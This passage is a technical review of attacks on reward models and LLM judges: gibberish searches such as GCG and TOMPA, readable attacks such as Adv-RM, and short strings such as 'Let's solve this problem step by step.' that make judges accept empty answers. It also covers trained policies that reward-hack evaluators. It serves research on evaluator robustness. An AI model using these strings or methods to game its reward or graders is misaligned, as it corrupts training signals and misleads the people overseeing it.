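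The 26-point lead for readable text doesn't measure the gap between the best texts of each kind, because the role-play passage is longer than 20 tokens and GCG could not have found it however long it ran. A tester could correct this by giving GCG as many tokens as the passage has, starting one run from the passage, and keeping the best text from the whole run. GCG would then do at least as well as the handwritten passage, and any improvement would show how much more an attack can gain from the grader when its text no longer has to make sense.

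## What gibberish attacks found in reward models

A reward model outputs a score that usually has no fixed maximum, so a search can keep raising it, whereas an attack on a classifier has succeeded once the label changes. The search's final strings show what kind of text the model rewards most. Two studies have examined such strings closely, and the two sets of strings were very different.

### Every one-token answer, ranked

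Christian and colleagues scored each token in the vocabularies of ten reward models as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. All ten are based on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models.

The 2-billion-parameter model, which is based on Gemma, gave its highest scores to two forms of "LOVE", one of which scored +4.56. "Felicity" scored +4.47. "Sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, scored +4.22. Tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share had a mean score of −5.28 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so "LOVE" was about seven standard deviations above the mean. A 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model from the same developer gave its highest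 score to "freedom" (+3.36) and its lowest to the code fragment ".assertFalse" (−11.43).

Some code tokens ranked near the top, however, in the same developer's 8-billion-parameter model, which is based on Llama 3. "LOVE" also ranked first there, but an end-of-text marker ranked second, ".Nullable" sixth and "InterruptedException" twentieth. This model gives a few meaningless tokens scores as high as "love", even when each is the entire answer.

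It is hard to identify errors in such a ranking, because answers like "freedom" aren't clearly right or wrong. As an outside standard, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website had made between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, a model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.29), compared with 50% expected by chance. Two models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. The visitors were self-selected and saw pictures of the items, so the disagreement may not all come from flaws in the models.

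Some low scores are harder to defend, such as the one for "Homosexuals", which was the second-lowest of any token on the 3-billion-parameter model. A search for the lowest-scoring short answers on the 2-billion-parameter model returned results that included the word "Jews", both for a question about the greatest thing ever and for one about the worst. Since the word scored badly on opposite questions, its low score must come from something other than the question. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups are overrepresented among the rejected responses in the training data. These words are readable, so a search with no fluency constraint can also expose errors in how reward models score ordinary language.

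### Common words and the base model

More frequent English words also tended to score higher. This trend was statistically significant in all ten models for "the best thing ever", in eight for "the greatest thing ever" and in seven for "the worst thing ever". Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could explain the pattern for the first two questions. When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the trend was significant in two, five and eight models, respectively. The frequency bias therefore seems real but depends on the question, and much of the original effect for "best" probably came from sentiment. The bias is also weak compared with the effect of meaning, since uncommon words such as "felicity" and "sonder" scored high.

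The researchers suggest that this preference came from the base model, the language model from which developers built the reward model, because base models learn to predict common words. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), gives this idea some support. The team scored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", and words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom". On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five relationship words and no achievement words on Gemma-based reward models, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 on Llama-based ones. The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way before any preference training. The difference also appeared in reward models that the team trained on identical data, so it does not come from the annotators' preferences.

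### Longer answers found with GCG

Christian and colleagues then used GCG, the gradient-guided search over single-token swaps, to find longer answers on the 2-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring short answers for "the greatest thing ever" were "** LIFE." at +9.4 and "** LOVE **" at +9.0. The double asterisks are Markdown notation for bold type. "LIFE" alone scored below +3.9, so the asterisks and the full stop added more than five points.

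The asterisks may come from the way Gemma begins its answers. When asked the same question, the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 gives "**" the second-highest probability as its first token, after "Love". The follow-up study also found that this model favours these two tokens most strongly compared with a small Llama chat model. The GCG strings resemble the start of a Gemma answer, apart from the capitals, so they may be close to on-distribution for a policy based on Gemma.

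For answers of around 20 tokens, the researchers dropped "in one word" from the question. The choice of starting string affected the content of the result:

| Question and goal | Starting string | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best thing, highest score | A row of "x"s | "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" | +9.7 |
| Best thing, highest score | Sentences saying that no thing is objectively best | Text that includes "no universal best thing ever" and "bespoke bliss" | +9.3 |
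| Worst thing, highest score | A row of "x"s | "PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. ** This famous response WINS!" | +7.5 |
| Best thing, lowest score | Twelve high-scoring words, such as "LOVE" and "bliss" | Code fragments | −16.3 |
| Best thing, lowest score | A row of "x"s | Code fragments | −17.0 |

The two highest-scoring answers about the best thing are less than half a point apart, but one is about love and the other about subjectivity, as their starting sentences were. The searches for low scores produced similar text from very different starting points. Even twelve words of praise became fragments such as "SBATCH" and "invokingState".

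The high-scoring answers are all ungrammatical but related to the question. The one about the worst thing ends with praise for itself. Answers that called the question subjective scored well on both questions, especially the one about the worst thing. The researchers think this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, which would be a fault when a negative answer is appropriate.

The longer answers scored barely higher than the short ones, +9.7 compared with +9.4, although the two questions were not quite the same. The model may raise its score only slightly for more praise, or GCG may have stopped at a local optimum, and a handful of runs is too few to tell which. Christian and colleagues also didn't compare these strings with a well-written answer, so the scores don't show that the model ranks broken text above good text.

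### Training a policy to write non-language

Zhang and colleagues did make that comparison. Their method, the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), uses only the reward model's scores, so unlike GCG it is not a gradient-based attack on the evaluator. It computes gradients only for the attacking policy, which learns by trial and error. Neither method requires the text to be readable.

A policy that starts from a chatbot writes ordinary prose, and its early experiments stay close to ordinary prose. TOMPA gets around this by scrambling the policy's output before the reward model scores it:

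1. Before training, the attacker fixes a mapping from each token in the policy's vocabulary to a token in the reward model's vocabulary. The mapping stays the same for every prompt.
2. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
3. The attacker replaces every token according to the mapping and converts the result to text.
4. The reward model scores this text as an answer to the original prompt.
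5. The attacker compares each score with the others in the group of eight.
6. A training update makes the tokens that the policy originally wrote more likely if the response scored above the group's average, and less likely if it scored below.

The comparison in the fifth step produces a number called the advantage. For response $i$ with score $R_i$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

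Suppose a smaller group of four responses scores −18, −18, −17 and −15. The mean is −17 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. The update favours the fourth response even though its score is very low, so training can make progress long before any attack succeeds.

This procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It normally includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty, so the policy could move any distance to get higher scores.

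The policy needs no information about the mapping. If the mapping turns "the" into "Concat" and "Concat" raises the score, the policy will learn to write "the" more often. In principle, it could also learn a sequence of tokens that the mapping turns into good English, but TOMPA starts the search far from readable text.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of mapping the policy's tokens to the reward model's. In identity token mapping, the two models come from different families. Models store tokens as numbers, and the attacker reads the policy's token numbers using the reward model's vocabulary, where they stand for unrelated tokens. Any number beyond the end of that vocabulary becomes its last token. In random permutation, the two models share a vocabulary, and the attacker shuffles it once, leaving special tokens in place.

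In both cases, the attacker converts the scrambled tokens to text, and the reward model tokenizes that text as usual. The scores are therefore for text that anyone could submit.

### Scores above those of GPT-5's answers

The attacks targeted two 8-billion-parameter reward models from Skywork. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained each policy on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, then had it generate eight responses to each of 100 prompts from another collection. An attack succeeded if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

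| Text scored | Llama-based model: mean | Success | Qwen-based model: mean | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Identity token mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

When prompted for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the permutation attack on the Llama-based model produced fragments such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with several languages and punctuation. This output scored +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story. On a prompt about the worst thing about being a graduate student, the policy with identity mapping produced multilingual fragments and many copies of a reserved marker from Llama's vocabulary. This output scored +36.50, compared with +28.75 for GPT-5's answer. The marker may come from the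 rule that maps every out-of-range number to the same token.

If so, a developer might weaken that attack by removing reserved markers from text before scoring it. That would probably not be enough to protect the model, because the permutation attack scored ten points higher with text that looks quite different.

These attacks succeeded consistently across responses. With random permutation on the Llama-based model, the worst of the eight responses to each prompt scored +42.8 on average, and the best scored +44.5. The policy had never trained on the test prompts, so it had learned to write text that scores well after almost any prompt.

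The permutation attack on the Qwen-based model was less consistent, with 57 failures in 800 attempts. All eight responses failed on six of the 100 prompts, accounting for 48 of the failures, so more samples from the same policy would probably have helped little on those prompts.

Permutation scored higher on the Llama-based model and identity mapping scored higher on the Qwen-based one. This doesn't show which mapping is better, because the policy changed along with the mapping. On the Llama-based model, for instance, the policy was a Qwen model for identity mapping and a Llama model for permutation.

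### What the random baseline rules out

Random tokens scored low, so neither model gives high scores to strange text in general. The permutation attack also supports this, because its text was already gibberish before training, when the mean score was −18.15 and only 9 of the 800 responses succeeded. The mean rose by 62 points during training while the mapping stayed the same, so the high scores must come from particular patterns that the policy learned to write.

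Uniformly random tokens rarely repeat, whereas the successful attacks repeat the same fragments many times. The random baseline therefore doesn't show whether the models would give high scores to any sufficiently repetitive gibberish. Scoring the successful responses with their tokens shuffled would show whether token order matters, and scoring randomly chosen fragments repeated equally often would show whether the choice of fragments matters.

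### The jump at full length

In the truncation test mentioned in the first section, Zhang and colleagues cut off the identity-mapping responses to the Llama-based model at intervals of 256 tokens. The shortest pieces had negative mean scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The mean stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers up to 1,792 tokens and jumped above +30 only at 2,048, the policy's maximum response length.

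The researchers conclude that the effect depends on length. The ending could also explain it, because cutting a response short removes its last tokens, and this type of reward model takes its score at the end of the text. The policy was also trained on the scores of complete responses, so training did not push it to make the earlier pieces score well by themselves. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning instead would help separate the two explanations. If the score stayed above +30, the ending would matter more than the length.

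### Editing an answer instead of writing one

Other recent attacks start from a bad answer and change it until it scores higher than a good one. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama and attacked it on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2. Each prompt came with one good response and three rejected ones, and the model initially ranked the good one first. A beam search edited each rejected response for up to 512 steps, scoring 256 candidates per step, and stopped when the edited response outscored the good one.

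The attack succeeded for 95.3% of the rejected responses, in 94 steps on average, when it chose token swaps using HotFlip's gradient estimate. Random typos and misplaced words did almost as well, succeeding for 93.3% in 98 steps. Swaps from a masked language model, which proposes words that fit the surrounding text, worked best. They succeeded for 99.3% in only 49 steps, without access to the reward model's gradient.

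The search stopped as soon as an answer won, so the results show how quickly each method reached a threshold, not how high it could score. They don't show that natural-looking edits can reach higher scores than gibberish. Natural swaps also make it harder to be sure that a win is an error. Swapping in dozens of words that fit their context could improve a bad answer, for example by correcting a fact, so the higher score might be deserved.

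Short strings can fool other kinds of reward model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites experiments in which language models checked mathematical solutions against a reference answer and accepted empty symbols and nonsensical responses as correct. *AdvJudge-Zero* took strings that a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge had accepted and tested them on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5. The strings raised the share of bad responses scoring at least 4 from 38% to 81%. Their perplexities were between about 1 and 100, whereas those of GCG strings typically range from a million to a hundred million, so the *AdvJudge-Zero* strings are not gibberish by that measure.

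### Two kinds of gibberish

The word "gibberish" covers at least two kinds of text. One is broken language whose words still relate to the question, such as "authentic Love". A reader can guess why it scores well and test the guess by deleting a word. The other is strings with no apparent meaning, such as TOMPA's, which give the reader no basis for a guess. Testers should include examples in their reports to show which kind a search found.

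Some of TOMPA's strings may have lower perplexity than a short jumble of approving words, because the strings are long and repetitive, and repetition lowers perplexity. A perplexity filter may therefore be less likely to flag those strings than the jumble. This is worth measuring before relying on such a filter.

The two main studies used different reward models, lengths and search methods, and any of these differences could explain why their searches produced such different text.

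How well a single token scores depends on the reward model. Christian and colleagues used the same question and no search on two models, and found code near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of the other. Code fragments scored lowest on the model the researchers attacked with GCG, but similar fragments appear in the highest-scoring responses TOMPA found for the Skywork models.

Length could matter because TOMPA had room for 2,048 tokens and GCG had only about 20. If the high scores require a long pattern, a search over short strings could not have found them. But longer strings don't always lose their meaning. When Tiwari and colleagues optimised 100 tokens to raise a process reward model's scores, the result was mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

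The methods also search differently. GCG can put "LOVE" at any position in one step if the gradient estimate favours it. A TOMPA policy has to write whichever unrelated token the mapping turns into "LOVE", and it may never try that token in a useful place. It could therefore miss a string of approving words that would have scored just as well.

A quick first test would score each study's strings on the other study's reward models. If "authentic Love" scored above GPT-5's answer on the Skywork models, TOMPA's search would have missed an easy attack. A better test would run both methods on the same reward model with the same 20-token limit, then raise the limit to see whether the approving words disappear, and at what length.

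## Readable attacks on reward models, and both kinds tried on the same models

A tester could measure the gap on a reward model by running the same gradient search with and without a fluency constraint. Researchers have done this for text classifiers and matching models, but no published study appears to have done it for a reward model to find errors. Most of the evidence on readable attacks comes from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which differ from gradient searches in more than the readability of their text.

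### Gradient searches meant to improve answers

Two recent methods do follow a reward model's gradient while keeping the text likely, but their purpose is to improve a chatbot's answers. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, introduced SEA (Simple Energy Adaptation). It starts from an answer $y$ that a language model has written to a prompt $x$, and adjusts the answer to increase

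$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\, r(x,y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model's probability for the answer and $r$ is the reward. This is a fluency penalty like those described earlier, except that the weight is on the reward. In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, $\alpha$ was 10, so one extra point of reward made up for a fall of 10 nats in log-probability. Like GBDA, SEA adjusts mixtures of tokens and converts them to text at the end.

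Yuan and colleagues also ran SEA without the log-probability term. The average reward fell from −5.61 to −6.46 on one set of prompts and from −3.64 to −3.87 on another. The fluency term may have helped the search reach higher scores, but this test doesn't compare a fluent attack with a gibberish one. When SEA converts the mixtures to text, it uses the language model to narrow the choice to ten likely tokens at each position, then has the language model revise the result. Both versions apparently kept these steps, so the language model largely shaped the text in both.

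SEA's results also show that a readable answer with a higher score can be a better answer. On 200 competition mathematics problems, SEA raised the average reward from 6.19 to 10.83 and accuracy from 27.5% to 32%. Counting every high-scoring readable answer as an error would therefore mislabel some real improvements.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, reran SEA and found that its text was often incoherent despite the fluency term. A separate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave SEA's answers an average of 7.34 for helpfulness, compared with 8.03 for the unmodified model's. In their own method, GGRO, the language model writes the answer, and wherever it is very uncertain about the next token, GGRO inserts the token that the gradient ranks highest and lets the model continue. It tries a few versions of each passage and keeps the one with the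 highest reward. GGRO uses the gradient less than SEA does, and at one typical setting the gradient chose about one token in ten. A tester could turn GGRO into a fluent attack by allowing many more tries. Lin and Zhang used fewer than ten, which they think keeps the search away from the extreme scores where reward models make the most mistakes.

They demonstrated such mistakes with a much simpler search. They sampled up to 48 ordinary answers to each multiple-choice question from a Llama chat model and kept the one with the highest reward. With more samples, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The reward model was the same Llama-based Skywork model that scored Zhang and colleagues' gibberish above GPT-5's answers, so it makes errors on both readable text and gibberish. The two experiments used different prompts and standards, so their results can't be compared to measure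 how much the two kinds of error differ.

### Readable swaps and gradient swaps

The editing experiment by Tamber and colleagues, described in the previous section, is the closest thing to a matched comparison on a reward model. Swaps proposed by a masked language model needed about half as many steps as swaps chosen by gradient, and the researchers found them much more readable. But the masked-language-model swaps didn't use the reward model's gradient, so the two attacks differed in search method as well as readability.

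The same attacks ranked in the opposite order on search models. Against a retriever, which finds passages relevant to a query, gradient swaps took 16 steps and masked-language-model swaps took 34. Against a reranker, which puts the retrieved passages in order, the two took 62 and 88 steps, respectively. One plausible explanation is that search models mainly score relevance, which broken grammar may not affect much. A reward model also scores writing quality, so bad grammar may cancel some of the score a swap gains.

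A test by Tamber and colleagues fits this explanation. They added unrelated but readable sentences to relevant passages and good answers. The score rose 31% of the time on the retriever and 21% on the reranker, but only 2.3% on the reward model.

### Why trained policies usually write readable text

A policy that starts as a chatbot moves away from ordinary prose only gradually, especially under a KL penalty, so its text can stay readable even if nothing in the training measures fluency.

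Such a policy differs from GCG in several ways, any of which could explain a difference in score. GCG uses the gradient of the score to improve one string, while reinforcement learning uses trial and error to change a whole network over thousands of prompts. The policy also usually writes complete answers, while the tokens from a gradient search are often attached to an existing answer.

A fairer comparison could use reinforcement learning for both attacks. TOMPA, Zhang and colleagues' method, scrambles a policy's output before scoring, and training ends in gibberish. Training the same policy on the same reward model without the scrambling would keep the algorithm and effort the same. The difference in final scores would then come from where the two searches started and what kind of text they could easily reach.

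### Making two reward models disagree

Training a policy on a reward model for too long doesn't reliably expose its errors. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as many steps as gave the best results, it often still wrote good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Their own attack, Adv-RM, therefore uses a second reward model to steer the policy towards bad answers. The policy's reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

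$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is the score from the second one, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of the initial chatbot's answers to the prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough to make any answer below the threshold a poor choice. Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so the second model's score has far more influence than the first's.

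An invented example with $\lambda = 10$, $T = 0$ and $C = 25$ shows the effect:

| Answer | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5 | 1.0 | −8.5 |
| Odd | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 |
| Broken | −0.2 | −3.0 | −25.2 |

The odd answer wins easily, even though the model under attack gives the good answer a higher score. Adv-RM therefore searches for clear errors rather than the highest possible score. Its answers can show that a reward model makes mistakes on readable text, but their scores are little help in estimating how high readable text can score, which a tester needs to know to measure the gap.

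In a setup where a 70-billion-parameter reward model defined the correct ranking, the full method succeeded 92.9% of the time on the training prompts. Giving the two reward models equal weight reduced the success rate to 16.4%. Removing the threshold reduced it to zero, probably because the policy could then get a high reward with text that both models scored badly.

An attack counted as successful only if the attacked model scored the answer above the average for the initial chatbot and the 70-billion-parameter model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below that average. On test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time, and the overtrained policy succeeded 1.3% of the time. Three other methods never succeeded: replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler), rewriting the answer in styles such as Shakespearean English, and using an answer to a different prompt.

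The comparison is rather unfair to the attacks that use synonyms or change the style, because they are meant to preserve an answer's meaning and so will seldom make a good answer bad enough to meet the strict criterion. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test GCG or any other gibberish attack, so their results show only that Adv-RM beats weaker readable attacks.

### Three reward models with different flaws

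They then attacked three of the leading reward models of early 2025. Four annotators compared attacks with ordinary answers, judging 50 samples for each method without knowing which method had produced which answer. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred it and the annotators preferred the ordinary answer.

| Reward model | Flaw that the attack found | Adv-RM | TextFooler | Overtrained policy |
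|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Nonsense in the middle of a long text | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The standard errors for the two Nemotron models are about 5 points, so the difference between 83% and 79% means little, but the lead over the other methods is clear. Language-model judges mostly agreed with the annotators. The one large exception was on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, where Llama 405B put the success rate at only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues point out that an attack may also fool a language-model judge, which would then underestimate the attack's success.

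The three flaws differ greatly in readability. A repeated prompt is fluent but useless as an answer. Text without punctuation is tiring, but people can read it. A long answer with nonsense in the middle mixes fluent text with gibberish, even though the policy that wrote it started as a chatbot. A tester therefore can't assume that every trained policy will produce fluent attacks. Measuring perplexity over short windows would help find the gibberish.

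Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, with some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The method partly guarantees this result, so it doesn't establish that each reward model has its own separate weaknesses. When Adv-RM attacked the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, it used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron as the second reward model. The search rewarded answers that the 70-billion-parameter model scored badly, so those answers could hardly get high scores from it.

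For the same reason, Adv-RM can miss errors that both reward models make. Disagreement is a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is large. The disagreement measure had a correlation of −0.70 with the 70-billion-parameter model's judgment of quality for Adv-RM's answers, but almost no correlation (−0.05) for ordinary chatbot answers.

### Optimised tokens on three process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on the same process reward models. For the gibberish attack, they used a Gumbel-softmax search to find tokens that raised the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The scores lie between 0 and 1.

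| Reward model | 2024, no tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 2025, no tokens | 2025, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

A hundred tokens made flawed solutions score almost as high as possible on Skywork-1.5B, and the same tokens worked nearly as well on problems that weren't used in the search. When the attack was limited to a single token, the best real token that the search found raised scores by only 0.05, while a freely chosen vector in the embedding space raised them substantially.

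The tokens barely affected Skywork-7B, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that its larger size gives it some protection. Tamber and colleagues found no such pattern in a newer family of Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, where the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack with edits.

The Skywork-7B results also suggest that the search worked poorly. One optimised token lowered the score, and 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50. A good search should rarely do worse with more tokens, so part of the model's apparent robustness may be due to the weak search.

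On Qwen-7B, the tokens lowered the 2024 score from 0.658 to 0.437. The search still had some effect. Tiwari and colleagues varied the tokens slightly and measured the volume under the resulting surface of scores. With 100 tokens, the volume was 1.57 around the optimised string and 0.42 around random tokens. It may be that inserting 100 tokens between a problem and its solution disrupts this model, and the optimisation undoes only part of the damage.

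Eight solutions per set is a very small sample. Before any attack, Qwen-7B gave flawed solutions an average score of 0.658 in one set and 0.287 in the other, so the choice of solutions mattered more than the tokens did. The 0.658 average also means that the model was missing mistakes even before the attack.

### Policies trained on the same reward models

For the readable attack, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's scores. They attacked the reward models Skywork-1.5B and Qwen-7B this way, but not Skywork-7B.

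On Skywork-1.5B, the policy learned to write elaborate solutions that raised its average reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. On Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence exploits the rule that a solution's score is the lowest score Qwen-7B gives any of its steps. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step, so a perfect score is defensible for the step but absurd for the whole solution. The fault therefore lies at least partly in using the lowest step score as the reward. Also requiring a final answer would block this particular attack.

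The token search and the trained policy's scores are not directly comparable, because the search added tokens to eight existing solutions while the policy wrote entirely new ones, and the two methods used different amounts of computation. For Skywork-1.5B on 2025 problems, solutions with the optimised tokens scored 0.924 and the policy's solutions scored 0.641, a difference of 0.28. On Qwen-7B, the policy scored higher, reaching 1.0 while 100 optimised tokens reached 0.437, so the token search must have missed better text or had no way to reach it.

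### How much of the gain was style

A policy could earn more reward by reasoning better, even if its final answers were still wrong. To separate reasoning from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the reward model was responding to the reasoning rather than the style, the scores should have stayed the same.

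The original policy's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's averaged 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, so the wording accounted for 0.169 of the gain, or 43%.

The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, so it didn't depend on the exact wording, but it may have come from longer solutions or more impressive-looking mathematics rather than better reasoning. Accuracy was 3–4% at best, so most of the final scores were undeserved. The 43% figure measures only how much of the gain depended on wording, and the unearned share could be much larger.

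The test would be stronger if the researchers had also rephrased the original policy's solutions, because rephrasing might lower any solution's score, for example by making the steps less clear. Their other experiments suggest that this effect is small. When they rephrased ordinary solutions, Skywork-7B's scores fell by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. However, the policy was trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which may be more sensitive to wording.

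### Why the token test gave the wrong forecast

In those other experiments, Tiwari and colleagues made readable edits to solutions without any optimisation. They tested Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B on thousands of pairs of original and edited solutions. Edits that kept the meaning, such as adding or removing words, changed the average score by at most 0.04. Changing the numbers in the problem, so that the solution no longer fitted it, lowered Qwen-7B's score by 0.85 and Skywork-7B's by 0.45. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen-7B's score by 0.78 and Skywork-7B's by 0.15.

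The results for pairing a solution with an unrelated problem are less clear. According to the paper, Skywork-7B reliably penalises the mismatch and Qwen-7B mostly does not, but the paper's table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen-7B (0.32) than for Skywork-7B (0.20).

A policy trained against Qwen-7B reached a perfect score with an empty sentence, although the model looked like the safer choice on most of this evidence. Rephrasing did not affect its scores, wrong numbers lowered them heavily, and the optimised tokens had little effect.

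The token search could not find that empty sentence because it had to keep the flawed solution, whereas the policy could omit it. The policy probably found the sentence easily, since chatbots often open answers to mathematics problems with something similar, and it only had to learn to stop there. A gibberish search over whole answers of any length might have exposed the same weakness.

One result in the editing experiments did hint at the problem. Removing the question entirely lowered Qwen-7B's average score by only 0.07, compared with 0.20 for Skywork-7B. A model that scores an answer nearly the same with or without the question is unlikely to penalize an answer that ignores the question.

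### Short strings that win reward

Another training run, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, collapsed in a very similar way. The evaluator was a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which compared each response with a reference answer and output yes or no. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and ended up as openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

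The researchers then tested ten short strings on several judges, using questions from five datasets. Four of the strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers, three in English and three in other languages. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error. The table shows acceptance rates, averaged over the five datasets, for the blank space, the punctuation marks and the English openers.

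| Judge | Blank or punctuation | English openers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 28% |
| o1 | 4% | 12% |

This small comparison of readable and wordless text involved no search, so the two kinds didn't differ in search method. The readable strings did better on three of the five judges, slightly worse on Llama 3 and about the same on Claude. Newer models have replaced all five judges, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Repeating the test on a current judge would take only ten short strings and no access to the model's weights.

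The averages combine very different results from different datasets, and a judge that seems safe on one kind of question can fail badly on another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 6% of grade-school mathematics problems and 48% of AIME problems. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern, at 54% and 15%.

Larger judges were not consistently safer either. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest strings, but it was also a very poor judge. Acceptance was higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, lower at 7 and 14 billion, and higher again at 32 and 72 billion.

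The researchers easily found new strings without a gradient, by looking for phrases whose embeddings were close to those of strings that already worked. One such new phrase, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16% of grade-school mathematics problems.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on those problems from 88% to zero. The judge may have been working out the answer from the question and comparing its result with the reference, although the experiment doesn't establish this. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to assess the answer.

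## Working out what the gap shows about the evaluator

Suppose a tester searches for high-scoring gibberish and high-scoring fluent text on one reward model, with the same effort for each. The best gibberish scores 30, the best fluent text scores 18, and a good reference answer scores 15. The 12-point gap between the gibberish and the fluent text could arise because the model's scores are arbitrary on text unlike its training data. The gibberish could instead combine cues that also mislead the model in ordinary answers, or carry a meaning that the model can extract and people can't. The fluent search may also have stopped too early. Several of these explanations can be true, but a tester can check each one.

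Most research on how gibberish works inside a network has used language models that write text, not evaluators. Developers build reward models from these models, so the findings are a useful guide to what a tester might see, but an evaluator could behave differently.

### Arbitrary scores on unfamiliar text

An evaluator's scores on text unlike its training data may depend on chance factors, such as the random starting values of the scoring layer or the order of the training examples. To check this, the tester can train several copies of the evaluator on the same data with different random seeds, then score the same attack texts with each.

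Scores from different copies have different zero points, so the tester should compare the gibberish's score on each copy with the reference answer's score on the same copy. Suppose the gibberish scores 15 points above the reference on the attacked copy, but the differences on four other copies are −9, +2, −14 and −5. Then the high score was mostly an accident of the attacked copy's training run. If the gibberish scores 11 to 14 points above the reference on every copy, the error comes from something the copies share, such as the data or the base model. Testing a copy built from a different base model helps to show which.

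Some drop is normal because the search selected the string for its score on one copy. The fluent text went through the same kind of selection, so it serves as a control.

When Song, Rush and Shmatikov tried their attacks on a reseeded BERT model, the gibberish transferred better than the natural text. That doesn't fit this explanation well, although the gibberish had higher scores to begin with.

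Rare tokens are another possible source of arbitrary scores. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find strings that make a language model respond as it would to a given natural prompt. The strings relied on tokens rarer in the training data than those in the natural prompts. The researchers suggest the model may have learned too little about these tokens, which could give the search a stronger signal.

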